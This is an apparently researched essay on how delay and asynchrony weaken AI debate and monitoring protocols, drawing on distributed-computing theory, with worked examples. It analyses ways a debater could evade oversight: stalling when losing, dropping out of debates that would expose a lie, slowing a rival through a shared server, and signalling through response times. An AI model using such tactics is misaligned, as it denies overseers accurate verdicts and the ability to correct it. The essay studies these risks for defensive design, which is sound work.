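# Asynchrony and variable latency in multi-agent AI oversight protocols

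## Rounds, delays and what an oversight protocol promises

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. A person can check a model's school arithmetic by redoing the sum, but mostly cannot redo a finished research project, and a weaker model has the same difficulty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and researchers have since proposed many protocols for dealing with it. Some are meant to reward a model for honesty during training, and others to catch a model in use when it says something false or does something harmful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes such a protocol as a program that calls one or more AI agents repeatedly and then asks a judge, either a person or a weaker model, for a probability.

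Each of those calls has a latency, the delay between sending a request to an agent and receiving its answer. Latency may be a fraction of a second or several hours, and some calls never return. Descriptions of oversight protocols usually leave this out and present the protocol as a series of rounds. A round is a step that ends only when every required message has arrived or the protocol has ruled it missing.

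### Three protocols and their rounds

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI agents argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false answer has a flaw the opponent can point out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The other, Bob, either objects that her argument would fail if a few sub-claims were wrong, or picks one sub-claim to dispute. If he picks one, the debate continues on that sub-claim until what remains is small enough for a human to judge directly. For example, if Alice claims that most published papers support some modelling assumption, Bob can dispute one of the papers she counts as support, and the judge then has to examine only that paper.

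Staged monitoring deals with actions more than with claims. A monitor is a person, model or program that reviews what an agent does and can flag or stop it. A staged pipeline orders several monitors by cost. The cheapest one checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger model, which passes the hard ones to a person. *Gate AI* (2026) gives timings for a two-stage commercial security filter, which corresponds to the automated part of such a pipeline. About 90% of requests finish after the first stage. The median request takes 53 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile, which falls among the requests that get a second analysis, is 571 milliseconds. These are the developer's own figures, and they exclude cold starts and bursts of traffic.

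*CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of turn-taking among agents, sequential and parallel. In a sequential debate, each agent waits for the agents before it, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of agents. In a parallel debate, all agents write at once, each working from the previous round's answers. The paper's method is parallel and ends in a majority vote.

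All three protocols assume that every participant answers. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) makes this unusually explicit. Three agents debate for five rounds, and a new round begins only after every agent has completed the last one. Sun and colleagues check for agreement after all the agents have answered, and then count all the votes. Li and colleagues give Bob two choices after Alice has spoken, and neither is to say nothing. In a monitoring pipeline, the person at the end sees a case only after the stronger model has returned a result. Under blocking review, where the action waits for the verdict, a monitor that hangs also stops the work.

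An experimenter can tolerate this because they can rerun a debate that hangs, but someone overseeing a deployed agent has to decide how to interpret a missing response.

### Where the delay comes from

The most obvious source of variable delay is the length of a model's reasoning. *Decision Models* (2026) reports the waits for 1,000 requests to each of several models. Qwen3.5 in its fast mode had a median of 0.28 seconds. With thinking switched on, the median was 52 seconds, the 95th percentile 94 and the longest wait 173. The increase varies a lot between models. A GPT model went only from 4.0 to 4.4 seconds when its reasoning setting rose from none to medium. Deadlines are harder to set for StartLux AutoThink, which reasons at length on some requests and not on others. Its median was 0.12 seconds and its maximum 118, so its usual speed is a poor guide to how long the next answer will take.

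Agents also use tools, for example to search, run code or operate a browser. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, instrumented ten agent applications and found that tools and environments made up the largest or joint-largest part of the delay in five of them. Latency differed by up to 32 times even among tasks that shared one component, so slow tasks in a single queue held up the quick ones behind them.

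Latency also depends on other users' traffic. When *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared light and heavy load on a model server, the average wait before a request was scheduled rose from 0.1 to 5.8 seconds. Slower generation added more seconds than the wait did, with the average for answers that used thinking rising from 36.5 to 74.6 seconds. Under severe overload, queueing can account for most of the delay. It reached 69% of total latency at the highest request rate in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026). But the same benchmark attributes most of its very long requests to agents that had stopped making progress and kept issuing calls. An overseer who sees only elapsed time cannot distinguish such an agent from one working on a hard problem.

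A single response can take many times longer than the median. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) timed systems that turn questions into database queries. One had a median latency of 38.8 seconds and a maximum of 546.6 seconds over 934 queries. The paper attributes the long delays to rate limits and queues at the provider, which raise the mean but barely change the median.

Outages last longer still. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and 24 hours at 17 model vendors from January 2025 to October 2026. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference software and operations. Outages are worrying for oversight because they can stop several agents at once. Two debaters from the same vendor may well stop responding together, and so may an agent and its monitor.

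Human review adds minutes or hours of delay. An agent may also stall on purpose if the rules or circumstances make a late answer better for it than a prompt one. A timing log records when an answer arrived but not why, so it is hard to tell from ordinary traces how often agents stall deliberately.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent distribution for agents in real use. It covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026.

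| Time in the Zhu and colleagues trace | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's full response to a request | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |
| Model generation within a request | 28.8 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min |
| Tool use within a request | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min |
| Wait for the person's next message | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 h |

The last row includes sessions that people left open overnight, so it overstates the delay of a reviewer who is at their desk. The first row agrees fairly well with Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which puts the median turn in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. Anthropic also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, to more than 45 minutes, before declining somewhat. Both sources are about programming, and a turn in a debate could be much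 shorter or longer.

Still, the shape of the distribution matters more than the exact numbers. The 99th percentile is about seventy times the median, and a round that waits for every agent takes as long as its slowest answer. A debate with three agents and five rounds needs fifteen answers. If each answer takes as long as one of these coding requests, independently of the others, a deadline at the 90th percentile (6.4 minutes per answer) would let all fifteen arrive in time in only about one debate in five. With a deadline at the 99th percentile (44 minutes per answer), roughly one debate in seven would still have at least one late answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and outages and shared queues break the independence they assume.

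People already set informal deadlines. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of user interruptions of Claude Code happened because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

### Three assumptions about delay

Suppose Alice and Bob hold a three-round debate before a judge. In round one, Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified and lists papers that she says support it. In round two, Bob is to name one of those papers and explain why it does not support the assumption. In round three, Alice is to reply about that paper, and the judge is then to rule. Alice's list arrives promptly, but twenty minutes later Bob has sent nothing.

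Bob may be reading the paper, or stuck repeating the same searches. An outage may have cut Bob off. Bob may have no objection and be stalling, or may have sent an excellent objection that hasn't arrived yet. What the judge can infer depends on what the judge may assume about delays. Distributed computing, the study of programs that cooperate over a network, has three standard assumptions about them.

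A system is synchronous if every delay has a known upper bound. Suppose Bob's thinking and the delivery of his message together take at most thirty minutes. If no answer has arrived by minute thirty, the judge knows that Bob has not sent one and can close the round. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), a paper on games in which players talk before they act, treats silence as one more message. This changes nothing in a synchronous system, because the recipient can always tell that the sender sent nothing.

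A system is partially synchronous if a bound on message delay exists but nobody knows it, or if the bound holds only after some unknown moment, such as the end of an outage. The judge can wait ten minutes, then twenty, then forty. Eventually the wait will be long enough, but the judge never learns when that happens. Any decision to treat Bob as missing may therefore be wrong, and a wrong decision does lasting harm unless the rules let the judge reverse it.

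In an asynchronous system every message eventually arrives, but there is no bound on how long it takes. Waiting, however long, therefore cannot show whether a missing message was ever sent. *Communication games* points out that a player who has sent nothing looks exactly like a player whose message is delayed, so a player can withhold messages for a while without any risk of exposure.

To reason about the worst case, theorists imagine an opponent called the scheduler. In *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, the scheduler and the players alternate. On its turn, the scheduler either delivers a message that someone has already sent or chooses which player moves next. It cannot read the messages, but it can tell them apart (for example, as "player 3's fourth message"). It must eventually deliver every message and give a turn to every player who has not finished. In the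 running example, the scheduler can delay Bob's objection past any particular moment at which the judge might rule, but it must eventually deliver the objection.

A guarantee that holds against every scheduler also holds for whatever mixture of queues and slow tools occurs in practice, so imagining an adversarial scheduler is useful even if no such opponent exists. It also helps reveal bad rules quickly. The same paper describes a game in which a trusted mediator names the player whose message arrives first, and that player wins. The scheduler alone determines the result, and under some schedulers a player does better by sending two messages instead of one. Much the same problem arises in a debate when the judge accepts whichever debater answers first.

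The scheduler seems too pessimistic for accidental delay, since delays in a real queue are not timed to do the most damage. It is less clear that it is too pessimistic when agents can affect each other's delays. The load measurements above suggest that if Alice and Bob run on the same server, heavy use by Alice might slow Bob down, though none of those measurements involved an agent doing this on purpose.

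### Correctness and termination

An oversight protocol promises two separate things: correctness, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict, and termination, meaning that it eventually reaches a verdict. Distributed computing calls the corresponding properties safety and liveness, and introductions to the field such as *Distributed Computing from First Principles* (Odoh, 2025) say that a critical system should violate neither. Debate protocols often rely on random sampling, so for them correctness means that a wrong verdict has only a small probability, which the analysis bounds.

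Either promise is trivial to keep alone, since a judge can avoid wrong verdicts by never ruling, or always finish by tossing a coin. A wrong verdict happens at a definite moment, but a failure to terminate can't be seen at any moment, because the verdict might still arrive later.

If Bob doesn't answer, the judge can keep waiting or go ahead. Waiting can't produce a wrong verdict, but it lets Bob deny Alice a verdict on a true claim by never answering. Going ahead ends the debate when the judge has heard only one side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a one-sided arrangement of this kind, under the name Propaganda, though they weren't studying delay. They measured how much better an agent scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. This advantage was clearly larger in debate than in Propaganda. The experiment was small, with 100 grade-school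 math questions and a single judge model, and it is an inference that a debate with a missing reply would behave like Propaganda. But the result suggests that losing Bob's answer removes much of the reason for holding a debate.

The rules could instead set a default move in advance for a player who stays silent. This is hard to avoid in the asynchronous theory, where a player may wait forever and the game still needs an outcome. *Communication games* describes two ways to choose the default: the rules can draw the missing action from a fixed distribution, or the player can leave a "will" that sets the action based on what that player has seen and done so far. A default combined with a deadline guarantees that the debate ends, but the verdict can still be wrong. If Bob's silence concedes the point, an honest but slow Bob loses a valid objection and a false claim passes. If his silence counts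 against Alice, Bob can defeat any true claim by saying nothing.

Monitoring has the same structure, but its failures have different consequences. A wrong verdict lets a harmful action through or stops a harmless one, and a missing verdict leaves the agent idle. Waiting can also affect the outcome, because the situation under review may change in the meantime. In the live game environments of *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the median response time of the model GPT-6.1-sol ranged from 5 to 31 seconds depending on the type of game, and the game continued during that time.

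The question is which of the two promises a protocol loses when delay is unbounded, and how much choice its designers have. Many results in distributed computing still hold without the bound, but under stricter conditions. For example, secure joint computation tolerates deviation by up to a third of the participants in a synchronous system, but only up to a quarter in an asynchronous one. A debate has only two debaters, so there is no honest majority to compensate if one stops responding.

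No published theorem or experiment appears to address AI debate under unbounded delay. The available evidence comes from theory about debates that proceed in rounds, from work in distributed computing and game theory that was not written with AI judges in mind, and from timings of agents that were mostly writing code. Applying any of this evidence to a late debater requires inference, and some of those inferences are much safer than others.

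## What debate's guarantees assume about time

Theorems about debate describe a game between two debaters and show that the judge reaches the right answer if both play well. None of the theorems below mentions delay, but for the original game it is fairly easy to show that slow messages postpone the verdict without changing it, as long as they all arrive. Some later protocols are more sensitive to delay, and training debaters on late verdicts is a separate problem.

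### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the original rules of debate. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after two statements would choose Bali, after three Alaska, and after four Bali again. The debate therefore ends when one agent resigns because it expects nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind,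 not when the judge feels sure. An earlier deadline would tend to favour whoever had spoken last.

Irving and colleagues treat whether lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question. Their proof covers an idealised version in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. "Time" here counts steps of computation, not minutes. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. If the number of statements may also grow polynomially, such a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This class includes working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, and counting exponentially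 many objects when each object is easy to check.

The proof is short. Write q for the question, H for the judge's program and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the statements. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on, and at the end the judge rules for her. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, so optimal play in the debate solves it.

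### Finding the error in a false total

Suppose eight files contain 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 and 8 errors. The total is 36, but Alice claims that it is 40. The judge can add but has time to open only one file. Alice must state how many of the errors she claims are in each half of the files, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes. They repeat this on the chosen half until one file is left for the judge to open.

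| Step | Alice's sub-totals | True sub-totals | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 + 23 = 40 | 17 + 19 | the last four files |
| 2 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 14 | the last two files |
| 3 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 6 + 8 | the eighth file |

The judge opens the eighth file, finds 8 errors where Alice claimed 12, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the false count in a different file, but whenever a total is false, at least one of its two sub-totals is also false. If she had claimed the true total, 36, Bob would have had no winning reply, because every sub-total she gave would have been true.

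This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues. In their example, the debaters repeatedly halve an enormous range of numbers to settle how many primes it contains, and the judge tests a single number at the end. With a million files, the same method would need only twenty halvings, or about forty messages.

Bob won because he could tell which half was false, which isn't always possible. Alice might argue that a very large number is prime because no range of smaller numbers contains a factor of it. A quick test may show both debaters that the number is not prime, but finding a factor would take them far too long. Bob then knows that one of Alice's sub-claims is false but not which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and much of the later theory tries to work around it.

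### What the proof uses

The proof depends on what each debater knows when speaking. In the example, Bob chooses a half after Alice has committed to both sub-totals. If he had to choose first and named the first four files, Alice could still say 17 and 23, and the whole error would be in the half that nobody would examine. Reversing the order of these moves amounts to swapping a ∀ with an ∃ in the formula, which can change whether the formula is true.

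Response times do not affect the verdict, because each debater's message is a function of only the question and the earlier messages, and the verdict is a function of only the question and the finished transcript. If some replies take a week instead of a second, Alice's opening is still the same, so Bob's reply is too, and so on through the last message. The judge therefore receives the same transcript and gives the same verdict. The scheduler also cannot reorder messages, because strict alternation leaves only one outstanding at a time.

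If the debaters make random choices, the same reasoning applies to the probability of each transcript, unless the delays reveal a random choice early. A dishonest debater also gains nothing by reacting to delays, because the honest debater's strategy works against every opponent. This extension to delayed messages is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem, but it is a short step and looks safe. The original game therefore remains correct in an asynchronous system. It also terminates, because it has a fixed number of messages and they all eventually arrive, though nobody can say by when.

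Besides order, the argument has three premises about messages:

- Every message comes from the debater whose name it carries. If Alice could send "the first four files" in Bob's name, she would escape.
- Both debaters and the judge see the same transcript. Suppose Alice sends Bob the sub-totals 17 and 23 but sends the judge 21 and 19. Bob disputes the last four files, where the judge has the true figure of 19, and Alice's false total survives. Something similar could happen by accident if she corrected a message and the correction reached only one of them.
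- Each debater eventually makes every move that the rules require. Without Bob's choice there is no file for the judge to open, and the proof gives no verdict. What the rules should do about a missing answer is a question for the next section.

A fourth premise is that the judge ignores how long the answers took. A program does this if arrival times aren't part of its input. In the formal model in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), agents exchange messages on a prescribed schedule, and the record of a debate contains each message with its sender and recipient but no time. A human judge may well see the time, and may read a long pause as a sign of weakness. Holland and colleagues show that an agent can keep its chance of winning high while choosing, among the arguments that would win, ones that convey something unrelated to the question. Response times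 could also convey such information, though the paper doesn't study them.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe debate in the same alternating form, with the number of rounds fixed in advance. The time in the title is the judge's reading time. They show that for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The full transcript may be far longer than what the judge reads, and the result does not limit how long the judge waits for the transcript.

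Under a lemma in the same paper, the debaters can skip a round if the judge would never read either message in it. The honest debater imagines an arbitrary reply from the other side and works out its next message from that. The judge must ignore the round in every possible run of the debate, which depends on the judge's program, so the debaters can't skip a round just because an answer is late. In the eight-file example, the judge needs all three of Bob's choices to know which file to open, so the debaters can't skip any round.

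### Three later protocols

Later protocols give Bob different tasks and offer different guarantees. In the table below, T is the number of steps in the computation or argument under dispute, d is the number of times Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims, and n is the length of the question. The number ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion and a majority is enough, ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 papers support it, one error overturns it and ρ is 50.

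| Protocol | Length | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient, limited memory | about log T rounds | The honest side wins whatever the other does |
| Doubly-efficient, with cross-examination | 2 messages | The honest side wins whatever the other does |
| Doubly-efficient, uncertain human judgments | up to T rounds | The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever the other does |
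| Prover-estimator | about d rounds | Alice is nearly always right at a Stackelberg equilibrium that she leads |
| Instance-optimal | d rounds, repeated about ρᵈ log n times | Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters |

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the problem itself requires, and the judge needs much less. The limited-memory version is a form of the halving game. In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob names one line that he says is wrong. In both versions, if Bob's message is missing, the judge has nothing to check, as in the original game.

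The version for uncertain human judgments works differently. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, step by step, and Bob can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, such as one where she leaves out a study. Human raters then examine that one step. If Bob never stops her, the judge accepts her conclusion.

A late message can produce a wrong verdict. If Bob's objection to step 40 is still on its way when the judge reaches the end, the transcript looks the same as if he had no objection, and Alice wins. The formal definition avoids this because both debaters send a message in every round, even if it is empty. In a real system, Bob would likewise have to send either an objection or an explicit "no objection" at each step, and the judge would have to wait for all of these replies. This prevents the error, but it lets Bob delay the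 verdict by not replying.

The order of moves within each round also matters. Alice states the probability of a step's outcome, and then a random number to which both sides contribute decides the outcome. If she could see the number first, she could adjust each probability slightly to get the outcome she wanted. Each error might be too small for Bob to object to, but together they might add up over thousands of steps.

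When every message arrives, the number of messages does not affect correctness, but long waits become much more likely as it grows. Under the assumptions of the earlier fifteen-answer example, about a third of forty-message debates would include at least one wait of more than 44 minutes, compared with 2% of two-message debates.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with obfuscated arguments by having Bob assign probabilities to Alice's sub-claims instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably identify an error in his probabilities. The method works only for arguments with limited sensitivity, measured by ρ. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem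 that came from an earlier version's definition of this condition.

Losing the last message would do the most damage in this protocol. The rewards at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the most that Alice can win or lose goes from 1/64 to 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. Only the last comparison uses a human judgment, and the earlier ones compare Bob's probabilities with each other. If Bob lies consistently, an honest Alice can lose a little in every early round and then win back more than she lost when a human judges the last sub-claim. If the last round never arrives and the system assigns rewards using only the earlier rounds, Alice may finish behind Bob.

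The guarantee is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and a follower, Bob, then picks the best reply to it. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that stops her from gaining much by giving false answers, but which strategy works may depend on hers.

Li and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Bob's method doesn't depend on who Alice is. He works out how much her conclusion depends on each sub-claim, then picks one at random with probability proportional to that dependence. If her original claim is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of keeping the debate on a false sub-claim, so a whole debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, this is one in sixteen, and 47 debates give a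 95% chance of catching her.

Across repeated debates, the judge can reject Alice's claim as soon as she loses one, because an honest Alice with a good enough decomposition never loses. Accepting her claim with the stated confidence requires every debate to finish. Alice loses at once if her decomposition fails a check, but the protocol has no rule for a decomposition that never arrives. If the judge ignored unfinished debates, a dishonest Alice could stop answering whenever Bob landed on a false sub-claim and answer promptly otherwise. Then 47 debates would catch her no more often than one would. This attack is inferred from the protocol, and Li and colleagues do not discuss it.

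A proof can be designed to tolerate an early stop. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single model for a limited number of rounds. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it if the rounds run out. The chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level wherever the review stops. However, true claims can be rejected, because each round is another chance to fail. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim over ten rounds is about 82%. If late answers counted as inadequate and lowered that rate to 95%, the guarantee would fall to about 60%.

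### Learning from late verdicts

All but the last of these results are about debaters who already play well, whereas real debaters have to learn to play well from verdicts. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether this learning would be stable. They describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to point them out. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Late verdicts seem likely to make such cycles worse, since the lying agent can keep winning until the verdicts against it arrive.

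The closest theory is about delayed feedback in zero-sum games. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (Ao, Cen and Chi, 2022) studies polymatrix games, in which each player plays a two-player game against each of its neighbours, using the same strategy in all of them, and the payoffs across all players add up to zero. The simplest case is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. At every step, each player sees the payoff each of its possible actions would have received and shifts probability towards the better ones. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. With delayed feedback, players see payoffs from an earlier step, when the other players were using different strategies.

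Their method also has each player use the latest earnings it has seen to forecast the next, and adds a small bonus for randomness to keep its strategy from becoming too extreme. The table shows how many steps are enough to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. It leaves out logarithmic factors and the size of the payoffs. The longest delay, in steps, is γ.

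| Feedback | Sufficient number of steps |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 1/ε |
| Random delays | (γ + 1)²/ε² |
| Fixed and known delay, with two learning rates | (γ + 1)²/ε |
| Any delays up to γ, with two learning rates | The average strategy converges |

With immediate feedback, halving the error takes twice as many steps. With random delays it takes four times as many, because the guarantee holds only for smaller learning rates. A known, fixed delay is easier to handle, because players can use separate rates for forecasting and updating and adjust both to the delay. For arbitrary delays below a limit, the guarantee applies only to the average of the strategies over time, and the current strategy may keep changing. This is a weaker result for anyone who wants to deploy the latest version of a debater. These step counts are upper bounds, so actual learning may be faster.

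A smaller game shows why delay calls for small steps and when play diverges. Alice chooses a number x, Bob chooses a number y, and Bob pays Alice x times y. The equilibrium is at zero for both. Each player moves in the direction that would have paid better m steps ago, with learning rate η, and also drifts back towards zero with strength τ:

x(t+1) = (1 − ητ) x(t) + η y(t − m)

y(t+1) = (1 − ητ) y(t) − η x(t − m)

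For small values of η and τ, the players settle at the equilibrium if η(m + ½) is less than τ and spiral away from it if it is greater. With τ = 0.1, they settle at learning rates up to about 0.2 when feedback is immediate, but only up to about 0.0095 when it arrives ten steps late. Without any drift towards zero (τ = 0), they spiral away at every learning rate, because each player is always responding to where the other used to be. Ao and colleagues use a more sophisticated update, so these limits don't apply to their method. In a game over probabilities, which can't grow without bound, the same instability would appear as continued cycling.

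Debate may need very precise learning. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the prover-estimator theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 90% of the time only if the debaters are within about ε = 0.00008 of equilibrium. If the rates above applied, 1/ε would be about 13,000 and 1/ε² about 164 million, before any factor for the length of the delay. The two theorems describe different games, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a worse rate could matter.

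Applying these results to language models is a fairly large inference. In the polymatrix games, each player has a fixed list of actions and learns what each would have earned. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible arguments and learns only whether the one it made won. Its strategy is also stored in billions of shared weights, so an update about one argument changes its behaviour elsewhere. The qualitative lesson that later verdicts call for smaller steps probably carries over, but the rates and limits may not.

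The type of equilibrium probably matters too. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to learn a reply to the particular Alice he faces, so late verdicts train him against an earlier version of her. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob's best method is the same against every Alice, so old verdicts still train him toward it. Their paper argues that dominant-strategy equilibria are much more stable to train for, but it contains no training experiments.

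Delay still matters after deployment if the developer keeps training the system on its work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use inside a company. The argument requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium, further training to keep the error rate from drifting, and stakes low enough that a few bad decisions can't do much harm. Given a perfect training objective, the bound on total loss is proportional to the product of the largest loss one decision can cause, the latency before retraining (k), and the square root of the number of time steps. If verdicts take a day instead of an hour and retraining has to wait for them, k grows 24-fold. To keep the same bound, the largest loss from one decision would have to be 24 times smaller. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make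 a strong safety argument of this kind, for reasons unrelated to latency.

Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the human judge's verdicts, because human time is expensive. This would also remove most of the wait for a human judge, but any mistakes the predictor makes would affect the verdicts. It wouldn't reduce delays caused by a slow debater.

### When unfinished debates drop out of training

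Training runs need a deadline for debates, and the simplest way to handle a debate that misses it is to discard it. This is harmless if the discarded debates are like the others, but they probably aren't, because how long a debate takes depends on its subject.

Suppose Alice's false answers would win 20 out of 100 debates if every debate ran to the end. Refuting her takes Bob a long time, so a deadline removes half of the debates she would have lost and none of those she would have won. That leaves 40 losses and 20 wins, and false answers seem to win a third of the time. If the deadline removed 90% of her losses, 8 losses and 20 wins would remain, and false answers would appear to win 71% of the time. If it removed equal shares of wins and losses, there would be less data but no bias.

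The bias can also work against honesty. If honest answers need long defences, the deadline removes debates the honest side would have won, and training makes honesty look worse than it is. In either case, the debates most at risk are those where the flaw is hard to find or the truth is hard to explain, which are also the cases people want debate for.

Even a small bias in Alice's average payoff can matter, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether training has worked in prover-estimator debate by checking whether that average is above a known threshold. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/256, or about 0.004. If the deadline removed just 1% of debates, and Alice would have lost an average of 0.5 in those, her average would rise by about 0.005, which is more than the entire guaranteed payoff.

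Debaters may also learn to cause the bias. Training makes Alice less likely to repeat what she did in a debate she lost, but she learns nothing from a debate the system discards. Habits that stall losing debates therefore escape correction. Over many updates, this could produce a debater that slows down when it is losing, even if it never set out to avoid a verdict. This resembles what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The effect of discarding debates on language models is predicted here rather than measured.

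Reducing the learning rate does not remove this bias, since smaller steps still lead towards the wrong target. Keeping late debates and applying their verdicts when they arrive avoids the bias but brings back the slower learning described above. A developer could also give extra weight to finished debates of kinds that often run over. If only a quarter of debates with long refutations finish in time, each one that finishes would count four times. This weighting works only if the developer can estimate the chance of finishing for each kind of debate, and if some debates of every kind finish. It fails against a debater that stalls every time it is about to lose, because none of those losses reach the training data.

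## Telling a slow agent from a silent one

A training run can discard a late debate and lose some data, but a judge who must rule on a particular claim has to decide what a missing answer means. In the earlier dispute over a modelling assumption, Alice had listed her papers and Bob's objection was overdue. Alice's claim could be true and Bob could have stopped for good, or her claim could be false and Bob's winning objection could still be on its way. The judge has the same evidence in both situations until the objection arrives, so any verdict given before then is wrong in one of them.

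### Why waiting longer does not settle it

The argument has four premises:

- Delay has no bound. However long the judge decides to wait, Bob's objection can take longer.
- The judge has no independent way to find out whether Bob will answer.
- Alice's message does not settle the question. If the judge could check her papers unaided, nobody would need Bob.
- The verdict is final. If a late objection could reopen the case, an early mistake would do less harm, but nobody could ever treat the verdict as settled.

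A rule that always ends must end even if Bob has stopped for good, say after three hours of silence. The scheduler can then delay a valid objection for four hours. If the rule counts silence against Bob, it rules against a debater who would have answered. If it counts silence against Alice, it also rejects her claim when the claim is true and Bob has nothing to say. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because a judge who accepts the claim with probability p errs with probability p when the claim is false and 1 − p when it is true, and one of these is at least a half.

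A clock doesn't help either, because it shows the same time in both situations and the judge has no upper limit on Bob's delay to compare it with. Regular "still working" messages from Bob don't solve the problem. Each one shows that he was running when he sent it, but he may still never answer, and a missing message may just be late.

This version for debate is an inference, but a well-known result about databases has nearly the same proof. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, describe a server that must report a value stored by another server while messages between them are delayed. However long the server waits, it either answers and risks being wrong, or never answers. They add that this can happen even when the network loses no messages.

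The premise about detection goes back to *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, a 1985 paper by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson on computers that must agree on a value. They assume no limits on speed or delay and no way to detect that a computer has died, so a dead computer looks the same as a very slow one. They also describe a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow participant can make everyone wait indefinitely, and every turn in a debate is such a period.

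Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements, rather than concluding that such problems are unsolvable in practice. For instance, a judge could use past delays to estimate the chance that a silent agent will never answer. Suppose Bob has a 5% chance of never answering, and otherwise responds as fast as the coding agents in the trace by Zhu and colleagues, where 1% of responses took longer than 44 minutes. After 44 minutes of silence, the chance that Bob will never answer is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%, so roughly one such silence in six would still end in an answer. The estimate also fails if Bob chooses his own delays, because he need not behave like the agents in the trace.

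### Three rules for silence

The judge can wait indefinitely, treat silence as a concession after some cut-off, or close the debate without a verdict. To compare these rules, let a win be worth 1 to a debater, a loss −1 and a debate without a verdict 0. If Bob has a weak case and expects to win 20% of the time when he answers, answering is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 to him. The last column shows an honest Bob who wins 90% of the debates in which the judge hears him, but misses any cut-off one time in ten.

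| Rule for silence | Weak case, Bob answers | Weak case, Bob never answers | Honest Bob, sometimes late |
|---|---|---|---|
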